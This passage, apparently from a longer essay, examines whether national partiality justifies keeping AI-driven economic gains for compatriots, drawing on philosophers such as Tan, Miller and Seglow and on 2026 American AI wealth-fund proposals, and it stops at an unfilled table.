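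Members of a family are much closer to each other than members of a nation are, but Hurka thinks a nation can do about as much good as a family. He argues that Canadians each benefit about as much from the rule of law and social programmes such as medicare, the public health insurance system, as they do from their families.

One objection is that Canadians would be just as healthy if a foreign government ran an equally good system for them, so medicare seems to be a useful service rather than a reason to value the tie itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Hurka's behalf, that what matters is having taken part in a community that produced these benefits over generations. Canadians took part by arguing for medicare, voting for it and paying for it.

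This answer saves the theory, but it would put long-serving foreign workers ahead of citizens who left as babies, which is the same awkward result as basing the dividend on cooperation. People from different countries also achieve great things together. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped the World Health Organization wipe out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people. Americans and Russians had little contact in doing it, so Hurka's view would give them a reason to favour each other, though only a weak one.

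On this view, Americans' reason to favour one another would come from what they had already done together, such as setting up Social Security, and not from the AI boom itself. If a few companies produced the AI gains and everyone else just received a cheque, the boom would add little to that history. A public project that citizens chose, paid for and helped to run would add more.

### Is national loyalty like racial loyalty?

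Most people condemn favouring one's own race. People don't choose their nationality any more than their race, so why should favouring one's compatriots be acceptable?

Warm feelings towards a group don't show that ties to it have moral weight. McMahan describes experiments in which psychologists told people that they belonged to a group who overestimated the number of dots on a screen. The participants began to favour others who supposedly did the same, though nobody thinks that this tie matters morally.

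An appeal to shared virtues does little better. Racists usually treat skin colour as a sign of some deeper quality, such as honesty or intelligence, but no race has a monopoly on these qualities, and many members of every race lack them. People who defend national loyalty by appealing to national character make a similar mistake, McMahan argues, although a common upbringing does make some traits more common in one country than in another. Even a virtue that all compatriots and no foreigners had would permit only a little favouritism. Two philosophers who both love rational argument don't owe each other anything for that reason. If they did, either could end the obligation by ceasing to value rational argument.

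Hurka's theory gives a better reason for treating national and racial loyalty differently. Strangers of the same race have not usually built or run anything together as members of that race, while the citizens of a country keep its courts and hospitals going. But this defends only the part of national loyalty that rests on joint activity, so it doesn't support distributing the dividend by ancestry.

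McMahan ends up close to this position. He thinks compatriots have special duties because they cooperate and have reason to be grateful, not because they are alike. A nation gives its members a language, a store of art and ideas, and much of what makes a decent life possible. They owe it gratitude, as people may owe their parents gratitude even if the parents were nothing special. They owe this gratitude to the nation as a whole, and to individual compatriots only where helping them helps the nation.

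Gratitude would shape how a country spent its AI money. It would be a good reason for a Welsh government to pay for AI systems that work well in Welsh, or for any government to look after its archives and schools, but it is a weaker reason to send everyone a cheque. People also owe gratitude to foreigners, because most nations have had help from others. For example, an American who is grateful for the English language and the numerals she uses has people in England, India and the Arab world to thank.

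Few people condemn racial solidarity among members of persecuted groups, and McMahan thinks their common fate justifies it better than their race does. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, makes a similar point with an imaginary case. Terrorists attack two beach resorts, each full of tourists from one country, and choose the victims for their nationality. Before the attack, the tourists at each resort merely happened to share a nationality, but now the survivors have a reason to help their own compatriots first.

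AI could create milder versions of this. If a government denies chips to everyone in another country because of where they live, their nationality matters to them in a new way, and they have reason to pool what they have. Citizens of the country that issues the licences can't use this argument, since nobody has shut them out. So shared misfortune gives the farmer and her compatriots a better reason for national loyalty than it gives the people who will receive the dividend.

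### Nations with bad histories

Miller's test excludes groups that are inherently unjust, such as the Ku Klux Klan. A group is inherently unjust if it exists to do wrong, not merely if its members sometimes do. Nearly every nation has done terrible things, but so have many families, and few people conclude that families create no duties.

Some critics put nations in the same class as the Klan because nations always claim a right to keep outsiders away from the resources on their territory, even when those outsiders suffer severe harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this argument assumes a particular theory of global justice, when the dispute is about whether nations may give their own members some priority. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the defence of nations, because nobody can say that nations belong in a different class without assuming something about what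 they owe outsiders.

Abizadeh and Gilabert make the condition more general. They agree that some relationships are valuable for their own sake, but deny that any is valuable no matter what. A friendship is good because it is part of a good human life, and it can stop creating special duties if it involves wronging others. On their view, whether a special duty exists at all depends partly on everyone's equal worth. Scheffler instead sees equality and loyalty as separate values that people have to balance, partly because special ties can add to the advantages of people who are already well off.

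A country's bad history can also undermine the idea that compatriots share a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American Revolution, which many Americans remember as an uprising of the whole people against the British, although many Black Americans fought on the British side. People whose ancestors the country enslaved have had a very different history with it, which makes it harder to justify favouring compatriots on the basis of a common history of doing good.

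Call-centre workers in Manila may also have a stronger claim to the dividend because of colonial history. Scheffler distinguishes associative duties from reparative ones, which people owe to those they have wronged. Reparative duties don't depend on citizenship. The United States ruled the Philippines as a colony for most of the years between 1898 and 1946. If a country can inherit reparative duties, these workers might have a claim on American AI gains that people in France don't have.

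### Which interests does the tie cover?

Davis calls some ties restricted in scope, because they give people reasons only about certain interests in certain settings. A trade unionist may owe a fellow member support in a pay dispute, but not help with her mortgage. Members of a string quintet may prefer to buy their cellist a new bow rather than give the money to famine relief, but they have no such reason to put her first if she needs money for something unrelated to the quintet. A parent's concern for a child is not obviously restricted in this way.

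Davis argues that nationality is restricted too. Compatriots have reason to care about a wide range of one another's interests, including health, safety and education, but mainly when they act through institutions they share. If a plane crashed on a remote island and one survivor could hand out the scarce supplies, it would be wrong for her to favour survivors from her own country, although few people would blame her for favouring her brother.

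Suppose a naval ship arrives with room for only some of the survivors. Many people would accept that the crew may take their own country's citizens. But a fishing crew that happened to come from that country ought to take whoever was in most need. Davis argues that the cases differ because the navy is an institution the citizens share.

A government that spends AI tax revenue is more like the navy, and an AI company is more like the fishing boat. If the company gives away access to its medical system, the location of its headquarters is no reason to serve Americans before Kenyans. Someone might object that the company depended on American universities and courts. Davis considers the same objection about the fishermen, whose country provided their schools and economy, and replies that the connection is too weak, because if it were enough, every meeting between compatriots would count.

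However, collecting the AI money through a tax office doesn't settle how much of it belongs to the country's citizens. The naval crew may give their spare bunks to fellow citizens, but if they pick up a crate of food that belongs to all the survivors, they can't feed only their fellow citizens. Likewise, the national tie guides the government only in handing out what belongs to its citizens.

The kind of benefit also matters. Spending the windfall on hospitals, or on retraining people whose jobs AI has taken, fits the interests that compatriots look after together. An extra payment to people who are already comfortable fits less well, though a defender could call it part of their general welfare. Reasons with a narrow scope can still be strong. Citizens may owe one another a great deal through their health service, as union members may during a strike.

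Lazar, in *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots*, allows less. He thinks sharing citizenship in a liberal state creates a duty to protect and improve citizens' shared institutions, but no duty to favour one another's interests. His view has about the same implications for the dividend as Kleingeld's argument, though he starts from the relationship between citizens rather than from a general duty.

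McMahan adds that partiality is easier to justify in giving benefits than in causing harm. A mother may buy her son an expensive present even when the money would do more good elsewhere, and she may save him from drowning rather than two strangers, but she may not kill a stranger's child to get organs for two of her own. Partiality toward compatriots has tighter limits than partiality toward one's children. So a government can more easily justify sharing AI profits at home than sabotaging another country's AI industry to protect them.

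### The order of love

The dispute reached a wide public in January 2025, when J. D. Vance, the American vice-president and a Catholic convert, gave an interview to Fox News. He defended what he called an old and very Christian idea, that people love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only after that the rest of the world. When the British writer and former minister Rory Stewart criticised this, Vance told him on X to look up "ordo amoris", Latin for "order of love". He asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to his own children.

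Pope Francis took up the phrase in a letter to the American bishops on 10 February, which criticised mass deportations and did not name Vance. He wrote that Christian love is not a "concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He thought the true order of love was found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger, and in a fraternity open to everyone.

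Vance's question to Stewart has an easy answer, but it is about duties to one's own children. Extending that answer to fellow citizens requires a further argument of the kind Miller and Hurka try to supply. Listing our duties in order from family outwards hides the need for this argument. The list Sidgwick recorded among the Victorians moved outwards in the same way and ended with race.

The parable of the Good Samaritan doesn't settle the question either. It shows that a stranger in urgent need has a claim on whoever can help, which most defenders of national partiality accept, but not that the Samaritan owed the injured man everything he owed his own family. The Samaritan takes him to an inn, pays for his care and continues his journey.

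Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who worked out the order of love in detail, offers Vance less support than the Latin phrase suggests. He thought people should usually help those closest to them first, but that different ties come first in different matters: relatives in family life, fellow citizens in civic affairs, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield. This is close to Davis's idea of scope. Aquinas added that a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent, and that no general rule could settle every case between the closer person and the needier one. On his view, sharing out tax revenue may well be a civic affair in which citizens come first, but not if the farmer's child is dying for lack of a medicine the money could buy.

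## Does global equality still come first if national ties count?

Even if Aquinas was right that fellow citizens come first in civic affairs, and the tie itself gives them reasons to favour one another, they may do so only with what belongs to them. The naval crew's crate of food did not meet this condition because it belonged to all the survivors. Tan's case for putting global equality first rests on the same condition, which he applies to everything a country has.

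### Tan's argument

A city official pays her taxes and spends much of what is left on piano lessons for her daughter. Nobody thinks she owes the neighbour's son the same lessons. But if she gives her daughter a city job ahead of better candidates, people call it nepotism. Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, points out that people already treat friendship as having limits when they complain that it has turned into cronyism. His argument extends this thought to citizens:

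1. Some ties, such as friendship, give people special duties to each other. Tan grants for the sake of argument that citizenship is one of them.
2. People must carry out these duties with what is rightly theirs. The official can't pay for the piano lessons out of the city's budget.
3. What is rightly theirs depends on what they owe to everyone else. The official's salary is hers to spend only after tax.
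4. The same holds for citizens, who can't know how much they have to share until they know what they owe to foreigners.
5. So global justice comes first, and compatriots may favour each other with what remains.

Tan stresses that limiting a tie is different from reducing it to something else. If a man knows that the brakes have failed on a van his friend is selling, he has to warn the buyer, whatever the friend wants. His duty to strangers limits his loyalty, but that doesn't mean the friendship exists to protect strangers. Tan's *Conclusion* (2004) to *Justice without Borders* applies this to patriotism, which can have limits and still matter for more than its results. Goodin also limits partiality, but he treats citizenship as only a way of assigning general duties.

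Critics complain that step 4 assumes what Tan wants to prove. If Americans owe foreigners only emergency help, they may share nearly all the AI gains among themselves. Tan replies that equality is the default for anyone who believes in it at home, and that his opponents haven't shown why it should stop at the border. Whether he is right depends on the arguments of Blake, Nagel and Sangiovanni that equality is owed only among people who share a state. But a reader who found one of those arguments convincing could still accept the rest of Tan's reasoning and conclude in step 4 that Americans owe foreigners less. So the argument supports the priority of global justice better than it supports global equality.

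Another critic might agree that citizens owe foreigners equality, but hold that their duties to fellow citizens sometimes outweigh it. Tan answers with the example of a criminal gang, whose members may have real duties to one another but must still respect other people's property. If joining a group could cancel the duties someone already had, anyone could escape a demanding duty by taking on an easier one.

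The gang is an easy case because its members rob people. Most of us give loyalty more weight against a duty to help others than against a duty not to rob them. Many tax systems let parents pay less than childless people on the same salary, so family ties affect what people owe to strangers. Tan could reply that the tax allowance is part of a fair system, open to every parent and acceptable to people without children. The global equivalent would be a rule that let every country hold something back for its own people. That seems reasonable, and it would still put global equality before national ties, as Tan does, but a rich country couldn't write the rule for itself.

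### Sharing $4 trillion

People who accept both kinds of duty could combine them differently from Tan. They could weigh everyone's interests together but give extra weight to those of compatriots, so that a large enough benefit to foreigners would still outweigh a smaller one to compatriots. Or they could set a global minimum and let countries do as they like with everything above it.

An invented example shows how much these approaches differ. Country A has 100 million people, each with an income of $80,000 a year. Country B, where the farmer lives, has 400 million people, each with $8,000 a year. AI brings A an extra $4 trillion a year, or $40,000 per person. For simplicity, everyone within a country has the same income, a dollar buys the same amount in both countries, and sharing the gain doesn't shrink it.

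Suppose first that global justice requires an equal split of the gain, so that everyone in both countries gets $8,000. A's share is $0.8 trillion, and on Tan's view its citizens may use it to favour each other. If incomes in A were unequal, they could give $80,000 to each of the poorest 10 million people. Tan (2005), in *Boundary making and equal concern*, argues that liberal nationalists can get what they want from a nation, such as a shared culture, a working democracy and social justice at home, without partiality that conflicts with global equality. An extra $0.8 trillion a year could pay for a good deal of all three.

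A stricter egalitarian would look at total income, not just the gain. After the AI boom, the two countries have a combined income of $15.2 trillion, or $30,400 per person. Even if B received the whole $4 trillion gain, its people would have only $18,000 each. On this view, A's fair share of the gain is zero, so its citizens have none of it to reserve for each other. How much partiality Tan's argument allows therefore depends heavily on the principle of equality used in step 4.

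Now suppose that justice requires only a minimum of $10,000 a year for each person. Each person in B needs another $2,000, so A sends $0.8 trillion and keeps $3.2 trillion. Under the equal split, A keeps $0.8 trillion and B receives $3.2 trillion.

Weighing national ties against global equality requires two further assumptions. The first is how much good an extra dollar does at different incomes. Economists often use logarithmic utility, under which an extra dollar is worth about 1/y to someone with income y, so it does ten times as much good for someone on $8,000 as for someone on $80,000. The second is the weight, w, which is how many times as much a benefit to a compatriot counts as the same benefit to a foreigner.

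Imagine A's government moving one dollar from a person in B to a person in A. The person in B loses 1/y_B. The person in A gains 1/y_A, which the government counts as w/y_A. If the gain is bigger than the loss, the government should keep moving dollars to A, and if it is smaller, it should move them to B. It should stop when the two are equal:

w / y_A = 1 / y_B, which means y_A = w × y_B

So whenever both countries receive part of the gain, A's income should be w times B's. With a weight of 5, A's people should end up with five times as much as B's, which happens when each person in B receives about $8,900 of the gain and each person in A about $4,400.

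The rule also shows when the gain should not be split. If B receives the whole gain, A's income is $80,000 and B's is $18,000, a ratio of about 4.4. If w is below that ratio, the rule requires B to receive the whole gain and part of A's old income as well. If A keeps the whole gain, the incomes are $120,000 and $8,000, a ratio of 15, so A should keep it all only if w is 15 or more.

| How A shares the gain | Income per person in A | Income per person in B | Total sent to B |
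|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps everything | $120,000 | $8,000 | nothing |
| Minimum of $10,000 | $112,000 | $10,000 | $0.8 trillion |
| Equal split of the gain | $88,000 | $16,000 | $3.2 trillion |
| Compatriots count 5 times as much | about $84,400 | about $16,900 | about $3.6 trillion |
| B receives everything | $80,000 | $18,000 | $4 trillion |

Even a weight of 5 leaves A's people with less than an equal split would. This is because the weighted rule, unlike the equal split, takes into account how rich people already are, and A starts out ten times as rich. Under the weighted rule, A's government would need a weight of 5.5 to justify an equal split and 11.2 to justify sending only enough for the minimum.

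These numbers assume logarithmic utility. More generally, an extra dollar can be worth 1/y^η, where a higher η (the Greek letter eta) means that money loses value faster as people get richer, and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. The same reasoning then gives y_A / y_B = w^(1/η), so the thresholds change a lot with η.

| η | What doubling someone's income does to the value of an extra dollar | B receives everything if w is below | A keeps everything if w is at least |
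|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cuts it by about 30% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | halves it | 4.4 | 15 |
| 2 | cuts it by three quarters | 19.8 | 225 |

If a dollar did as much good for a rich person as for a poor one, any weight above 1 on compatriots would let A keep the whole gain. A weight is therefore hard to interpret without a view about how much an extra dollar helps people at different incomes. Two officials could both count compatriots five times as much and still disagree about whether to keep the whole gain or send it all abroad, because they differ on how much more a dollar helps poorer people.

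The sums also leave out incentives. If A expected to lose nine-tenths of every gain, its companies might build less, and B would then get a large share of a smaller amount. A global egalitarian could let A keep more for that reason, just as many egalitarians accept higher pay for surgeons if patients get better care as a result.

Still, the weights are a useful check on what a government says it believes. With logarithmic utility, a government that keeps all the gains is acting as if a benefit to a compatriot counts at least fifteen times as much as an equal benefit to a foreigner. Few people would say that curing one American of malaria matters as much as curing fifteen Kenyans. The government could answer that it never weighed anyone's interests because the money belongs to its citizens, but it would then need an argument about ownership, which returns to step 3.

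### Miller's minimum

Miller's view is closest to the $10,000 rule, though he doesn't set the minimum in dollars and his version is more complicated below the minimum than above it. *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller, 2005) treats duties not to harm as strictly impartial. A government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even if its own citizens would gain a great deal. For example, it may not poison a river in B to cool the data centres that pay for pensions in A.

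With duties to help, by contrast, Miller allows a government to give its own people's interests extra weight. When foreigners are in need because someone else has failed them, the duty to step in is, on his view, fairly weak and generally comes after social justice at home. If people in B have only $8,000 because of bad government there, A might owe much less than $0.8 trillion, or might be entitled to pay for its own social programmes first. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) objects that Miller leaves the strength of these duties unclear. This is a serious gap, because hundreds of billions of dollars in the example depend on how strong the duties are.

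It also isn't always clear which kind of duty applies. Tan imagines a village that stretches a net across a river to catch more fish. Enough fish get through for the people downstream to live on, but they have to work longer for the same food. Their basic rights are intact, so Miller's strict rule doesn't obviously forbid the net. Tan thinks the upstream village still owes them a justification, because it made them worse off. An AI system that takes over B's office work is more like the net than like a refusal to share the catch. Miller thinks fairness to foreigners in economic dealings can conflict with justice at home, and he offers no simple rule for deciding between them.

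On this view, once everyone has the minimum, life in A could improve enormously without A owing others anything more. Holtug (2011), in *The cosmopolitan strikes back*, thinks it shows too little concern for people who are worse off. He imagines a society that discovers vitamins that let people live for 400 years and refuses to share them, although it easily could. Everyone else already has a decent life of ordinary length, so the refusal doesn't seem unjust by Miller's standard.

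Miller replies in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that the discovery would change the minimum. Human needs depend on a common idea of a normal life, including its length. If some people lived for 400 years, that idea would shift on both sides of the border, and 80 years might no longer count as enough.

AI could plausibly cause such a shift through medicine. In the example, each $1,000 added to the minimum would cost A another $0.4 trillion a year, and a minimum of $18,000 would use up the whole gain. But Miller says the minimum depends on the idea of a human life, not on inequality as such. An AI drug that added decades to people's lives would raise it, but an AI boom that tripled incomes in A probably would not, even if people in B could no longer afford anything that people in A had come to see as normal. Holtug's worry therefore still applies to most of what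 money buys.

### Why not equality?

*Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* quotes Simon Caney's principle that nationality and citizenship should not determine what people are entitled to. On this view, a passport is as arbitrary a reason for having more money as a surname. If that is right, sharing a nationality does not by itself justify setting aside global equality.

Miller thinks this reasoning has a gap because "arbitrary" can mean two things. A feature can be arbitrary because nobody chose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. An actor didn't choose to have blue eyes, but their eye color is relevant if the script calls for a blue-eyed character. So the fact that people don't choose their nationality doesn't show that it is irrelevant to what they should have.

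Miller is right about the logic, but showing that nationality might be relevant doesn't show that it is. The script explains why eye colour matters for the film, and he needs a similar explanation of why nationality matters for income. His best candidate is self-government. In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, Miller (2005) argues that systematically pursuing equal opportunities across the world would leave nations no room to make their own decisions. If A's citizens voted for a shorter working week and B's didn't, their children would soon have different opportunities, and someone would have to undo the difference to keep opportunities equal.

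This is a good objection to exact equality, but it has less force against a rule that limits how large the gap may grow, since national governments already tax and redistribute without stopping towns from making their own decisions. In the AI example, B's people also never voted to lose out in the boom.

Miller's other main objection is that people in different cultures value different things, so nobody can measure whether two countries' opportunities are equal. He cites a 2007 survey in which 76% of Mexicans reported high satisfaction with their lives, compared with 65% of Americans, although average incomes in the United States were about four times higher. If countries were compared by life satisfaction, Mexico would owe something to the United States. This is a real problem when countries have roughly similar living standards. But cultural differences seem less likely to prevent anyone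 from telling whether people with incomes of $8,000 have fewer opportunities than people with incomes of $120,000.

Even Miller thinks great inequality between countries can be objectionable, mainly because it gives some countries power over others. If A sends B enough to meet the minimum and keeps $112,000 per person, A still has eleven times B's income per person and all the AI technology. Miller's concern about power might then justify limits on the gap that the minimum alone does not.

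### Nations, families and individuals

Tan's argument extends from friends and families to compatriots, and this step might fail because nations are too unlike families. Bascara (2016), in *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice*, agrees with Davis that a rescuer has a reason to favour her brother but not her compatriot. She would toss a coin to choose between a drowning compatriot and a drowning foreigner. She cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships, far fewer than the population of any country.

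Miller disagrees about the coin. He says a Swede who saves another Swede first is recognising someone who belongs to the same community of mutual commitment and would do the same for him, not rewarding a shared taste for pickled herring. This explains the choice but may not justify it, since members of a smugglers' ring would make the same choice and give the same explanation.

If Bascara is right, though, Tan's conclusion about priority becomes easier to defend. Justice limits what people may do even for their own children, whose claims on them are among the strongest. If national ties are weaker than that, they are even less likely to override what people owe to everyone. But Bascara's point weakens Tan's claim, which patriots like, that compatriots have good reason to favour each other with whatever is left after those duties are met.

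The comparison may also break down because nations, unlike individuals, don't die. Miller explains why this makes the analogy awkward when it comes to inheritance. A state could in theory stop careless parents from damaging their children's prospects by giving every 18-year-old the same sum of money. There is no equivalent moment for resetting a country's prospects, because people are born every day. Either the people who made a bad national decision escape its effects, or those born later have to bear them too. Tan has kept using the comparison. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book *Justice, Institutions and Luck* describes it as part of his account of national prerogatives, and lists the subject among those open to challenge.

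Perhaps Tan doesn't need such a moment. Governments collect income tax every year, without waiting for anyone to come of age or die, and countries could adjust their shares of AI gains in the same way. People in B would still bear some of the effects of their government's mistakes, but the gap would stop growing with each generation. This would satisfy an egalitarian who wants to limit inequality, but not one who thinks a baby should not lose anything because of decisions made before her birth.

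There is also no global equivalent of the tax office. The official receives her tax bill from someone else and knows that what remains is hers. A's government would have to work out its own bill, and it has a strong incentive to keep it low. In reply to a related point, Tan argues that people can know what justice requires even if nobody enforces it. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, yet it makes sense to say they have failed in a duty. But that target is a definite number, and without one for AI gains, A's government can always say that it has paid its share and is now entitled to look after its own people.

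### Loyalty among the rich

Even after an equal split of the gain, people in A would have $88,000 and people in B $16,000. If each country spent a tenth of its income on health care for its own citizens, A would spend $8,800 a year per person and B $1,600. People in both countries would be equally loyal to their compatriots, but those in A would receive more than five times as much health care spending as a result.

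This is the distributive objection to associative duties, which Scheffler developed and Lange illustrated with two friends and an outsider. Seglow (2010), in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, examines how it applies to countries. He points out that people in poor countries also have compatriots who owe them something, but those compatriots have less to give.

Seglow first considers a practical reply. Making rich countries poorer doesn't by itself make poor countries rich. Poor countries need fairer trade, debt relief, better schools and honest government, so a rich country that helped with these might justly go on spending more per person at home than abroad. Seglow accepts part of this. But debt relief costs money, and reforming trade takes time and attention that ministers could have spent on their own voters. The gains from AI are also a new sum to divide, so the conflict between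 spending at home and spending abroad is unusually direct.

Thomas Pogge and Diane Jeske defend the common reply to Lange's example, that special ties only add to what people owe. Tan's view has the same form. Scheffler thinks the reply concedes the objector's complaint, because it admits that compatriots have the stronger claim. Seglow isn't persuaded, because if A has given B everything that justice requires, it is hard to see what wrong A's citizens do by helping each other as well.

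He finds a different problem with it. If justice requires A to narrow the gap with B, A may have little left to spend on its own citizens' special claims. If justice requires only a minimum, A has plenty left, but the gap remains. In the example, equalizing total incomes would take more than the entire gain. The $10,000 minimum leaves A with $3.2 trillion, but its people end up with 11.2 times as much as B's, up from 10 times before the AI boom.

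Tan might not mind the first half, since he never claimed that rich countries would have much left over. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks, as Seglow does, that associative duties are real duties and not just permission to spend what is left over, because it is hard to see something as a duty if people never have the means to fulfil it.

Seglow argues that a more urgent duty can override a duty to compatriots without abolishing it. Someone who misses dinner with a friend to give first aid after a road accident does the right thing, but she still owed the friend dinner. Similarly, if A sends most of its AI gains abroad and therefore has worse hospitals than it could have had, its citizens still have claims on one another. Seglow admits that an overridden duty may look the same from the outside as no duty at all. But the difference could affect A's choices. If A could help B equally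 well by cutting its military budget or its schools, a government that recognized its continuing duties to its own citizens would have a reason to spare the schools.

He also thinks these duties don't require compatriots to put each other first. Citizens should maintain a decent community and a working democracy, which they can do without being better off than anyone else. To show that the duties aren't always overridden, he imagines two equally rich states that trade freely and each pay for their own welfare state. Their citizens spend more time and money on each other than on foreigners, and nobody has a complaint. If one state's economy later stalls, the other state has to help, and its own welfare state may suffer until the balance returns.

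This answers Scheffler for a world where countries are about equally rich. Loyalty is harmless there because each group has as much to share as the other. It doesn't answer him for the world of the example, and Seglow doesn't think it does. He thinks the demands of global justice currently come first.

### Partiality in an unjust world

If national partiality is permissible only within a just global distribution, it may seem impermissible now, because no such distribution exists or will exist soon.

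Tan thinks groups that favour their own members can be unjust even if their membership rules are fair. A men's business club can be criticised for excluding women, but also for helping people who already have advantages gain more. A rich country has the same effect when it closes its borders to poor people and its citizens share special benefits with each other. An AI dividend paid only to citizens of A would be a very large benefit of this kind.

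But Tan thinks people may do special things for their compatriots before the world is just, as long as they do their fair share towards making it just. If they had to wait for a just world, they would wait forever. A rich country may limit immigration, for example, provided that it doesn't also keep more than its fair share of the world's resources. By the same reasoning, A could pay its citizens a dividend as soon as it had sent B what it owed, even if other rich countries were still sending nothing. This standard is workable for a government that wants to behave well, but it is easy to abuse, because A's government would still decide for itself how much A owed.

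Bascara argues that favouring compatriots has the same structure as favouring people of one's own race, and is generally just as hard to defend. But people accept some favouritism within groups that have suffered discrimination. A university that gives extra consideration to applicants from an excluded minority is trying to correct an unfair start, and should stop once the start is fair. Bascara likewise thinks people may favour their compatriots' economic interests if and only if their country is poor and the global economic order treats it unjustly.

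This explains why poor countries deserve special attention, but not why that attention should come from their own citizens. Bascara answers that it is better for people to free themselves than for others to free them. Men can support feminism, but it matters that women make the demands. In 2013, just after a typhoon had devastated the Philippines, the country's negotiator Naderev Saño pleaded at the Warsaw climate talks for a fund to help vulnerable countries. He had lost relatives himself and spoke for others who had, which no sympathetic European could have done.

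So an Indian may give her spare income to poor Indians even if the money would do somewhat more good elsewhere. Similarly, the Philippine government could retrain its own call-centre workers before helping people in a slightly poorer country who had also lost their jobs. A's government could not use the same reasoning to justify its dividend, just as a university couldn't use the case for affirmative action to favour the group it had always admitted.

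Bascara's argument works better for voice than for money. Who speaks at the Warsaw talks, or runs a campaign or a government, matters more than who pays for a clinic. If a millionaire in Manila sends a cheque to a local hospital, it's hard to see why that counts as self-liberation when a cheque to a poorer hospital in Malawi would count only as aid. Bascara says that a country can suffer injustice without every citizen doing so, which makes the millionaire's case harder to defend. Her reasoning would support him more clearly if he helped to organise the hospital's patients, or pressed his own government to bargain for a better deal on medical AI.

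Bascara's argument also depends on the assumption, which she takes from Pogge, that the global economy is unjust to poor countries. She tries to include people who doubt this by saying that they at least agree that someone should do something about severe poverty. But charity for the poor doesn't explain a right to prefer the poor of one's own country. To explain that right, she needs the idea of a group freeing itself from something others have done to it.

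Bascara and Seglow would both object if A kept most of its AI gains today, but they disagree about the place of national partiality in a just world. Bascara expects the case for it to disappear once poor countries have a fair chance, just as the case for affirmative action would disappear once disadvantaged groups had one. Seglow thinks compatriots could then do a great deal for one another, because nobody else would have a stronger claim on the money.

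## What do national AI wealth funds offer, and to whom?

Country A and its dividend are invented, but American politicians and companies proposed similar plans in 2026. These plans would give the public shares in AI companies, usually through a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for citizens' benefit. AI may make shareholders richer while it takes over other people's jobs, and such a fund would make everyone in the country a shareholder.

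### Three American plans

OpenAI went first, in April 2026, with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of ideas it calls "early and exploratory". One of the ideas is a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The government and AI companies would work out together where the fund's first assets should come from.

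President Trump took up a similar idea on 5 June, telling reporters that a public stake in the big AI companies would be "a partnership with the American public" and "would make 'em rich" (Axios, 2026). Companies would donate the shares voluntarily. Industry sources expected a stake of 1% to 5% (Fortune, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make companies give much more. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, chips or advanced robots. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and hand them to the Treasury. It would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it. Start-ups would have to do the same once they grew large enough, and companies with other businesses would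 have to split off their AI work.

Under the bill, the president would choose a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and appoint its own representatives to company boards. They could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. By contrast, the government got no board seat when it bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, a deal that Trump holds up as a model.

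None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and records no action since 18 June, when he introduced it and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Sanders plans to introduce several AI bills, but Trump can veto them, as McQue (2026) notes in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

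Trump's own plan has moved no further. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House realised that a formal sovereign wealth fund would need Congress, so it bought stakes one deal at a time instead. Cato counts stakes in 41 companies, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in a TIME interview around the start of October, Trump said only "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

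### Who would get the money

OpenAI's plan is the clearest about who would benefit. The fund's proceeds could go "directly to citizens", so the retired citizen would receive a payment and the visiting engineer would not.

Trump has promised a benefit to "the American public" without saying how it would reach them. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that Congress created for American children in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). But income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government with no set purpose, according to Fortune (2026). If income from AI shares were treated the same way, nobody would get a cheque, and Congress could spend the money for any purpose.

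Sanders's bill would use the money for payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States". The first group includes a citizen living in Paris, and the second includes the visiting engineer, who may not belong to the first. Congress would have to decide who qualifies.

Trump and Sanders differ greatly on the size of the stake, but none of the three plans sets anything aside for people abroad.

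This is hardest to explain in Sanders's case. The bill's findings state that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". This is close to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's knowledge argument. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity. Sanders could reply that Congress governs the United States, and that other countries are free to tax AI companies themselves. But the Philippines can at most tax what the companies sell there, and can't demand half the shares of a company in California.

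### What the shares are worth

As of June, the latest funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. OpenAI raised money in November at a reported $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic sold shares to the public that month at $83 each, and by 3 December its market value was about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

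The table shows each stake divided equally among 342 million Americans and, separately, among 8.2 billion people worldwide. The yearly payments are calculated at 5% of the fund's value, the payout rate Sanders proposes.

| Public stake | Value per American | Value per person on Earth | Yearly payment per American | Yearly payment per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
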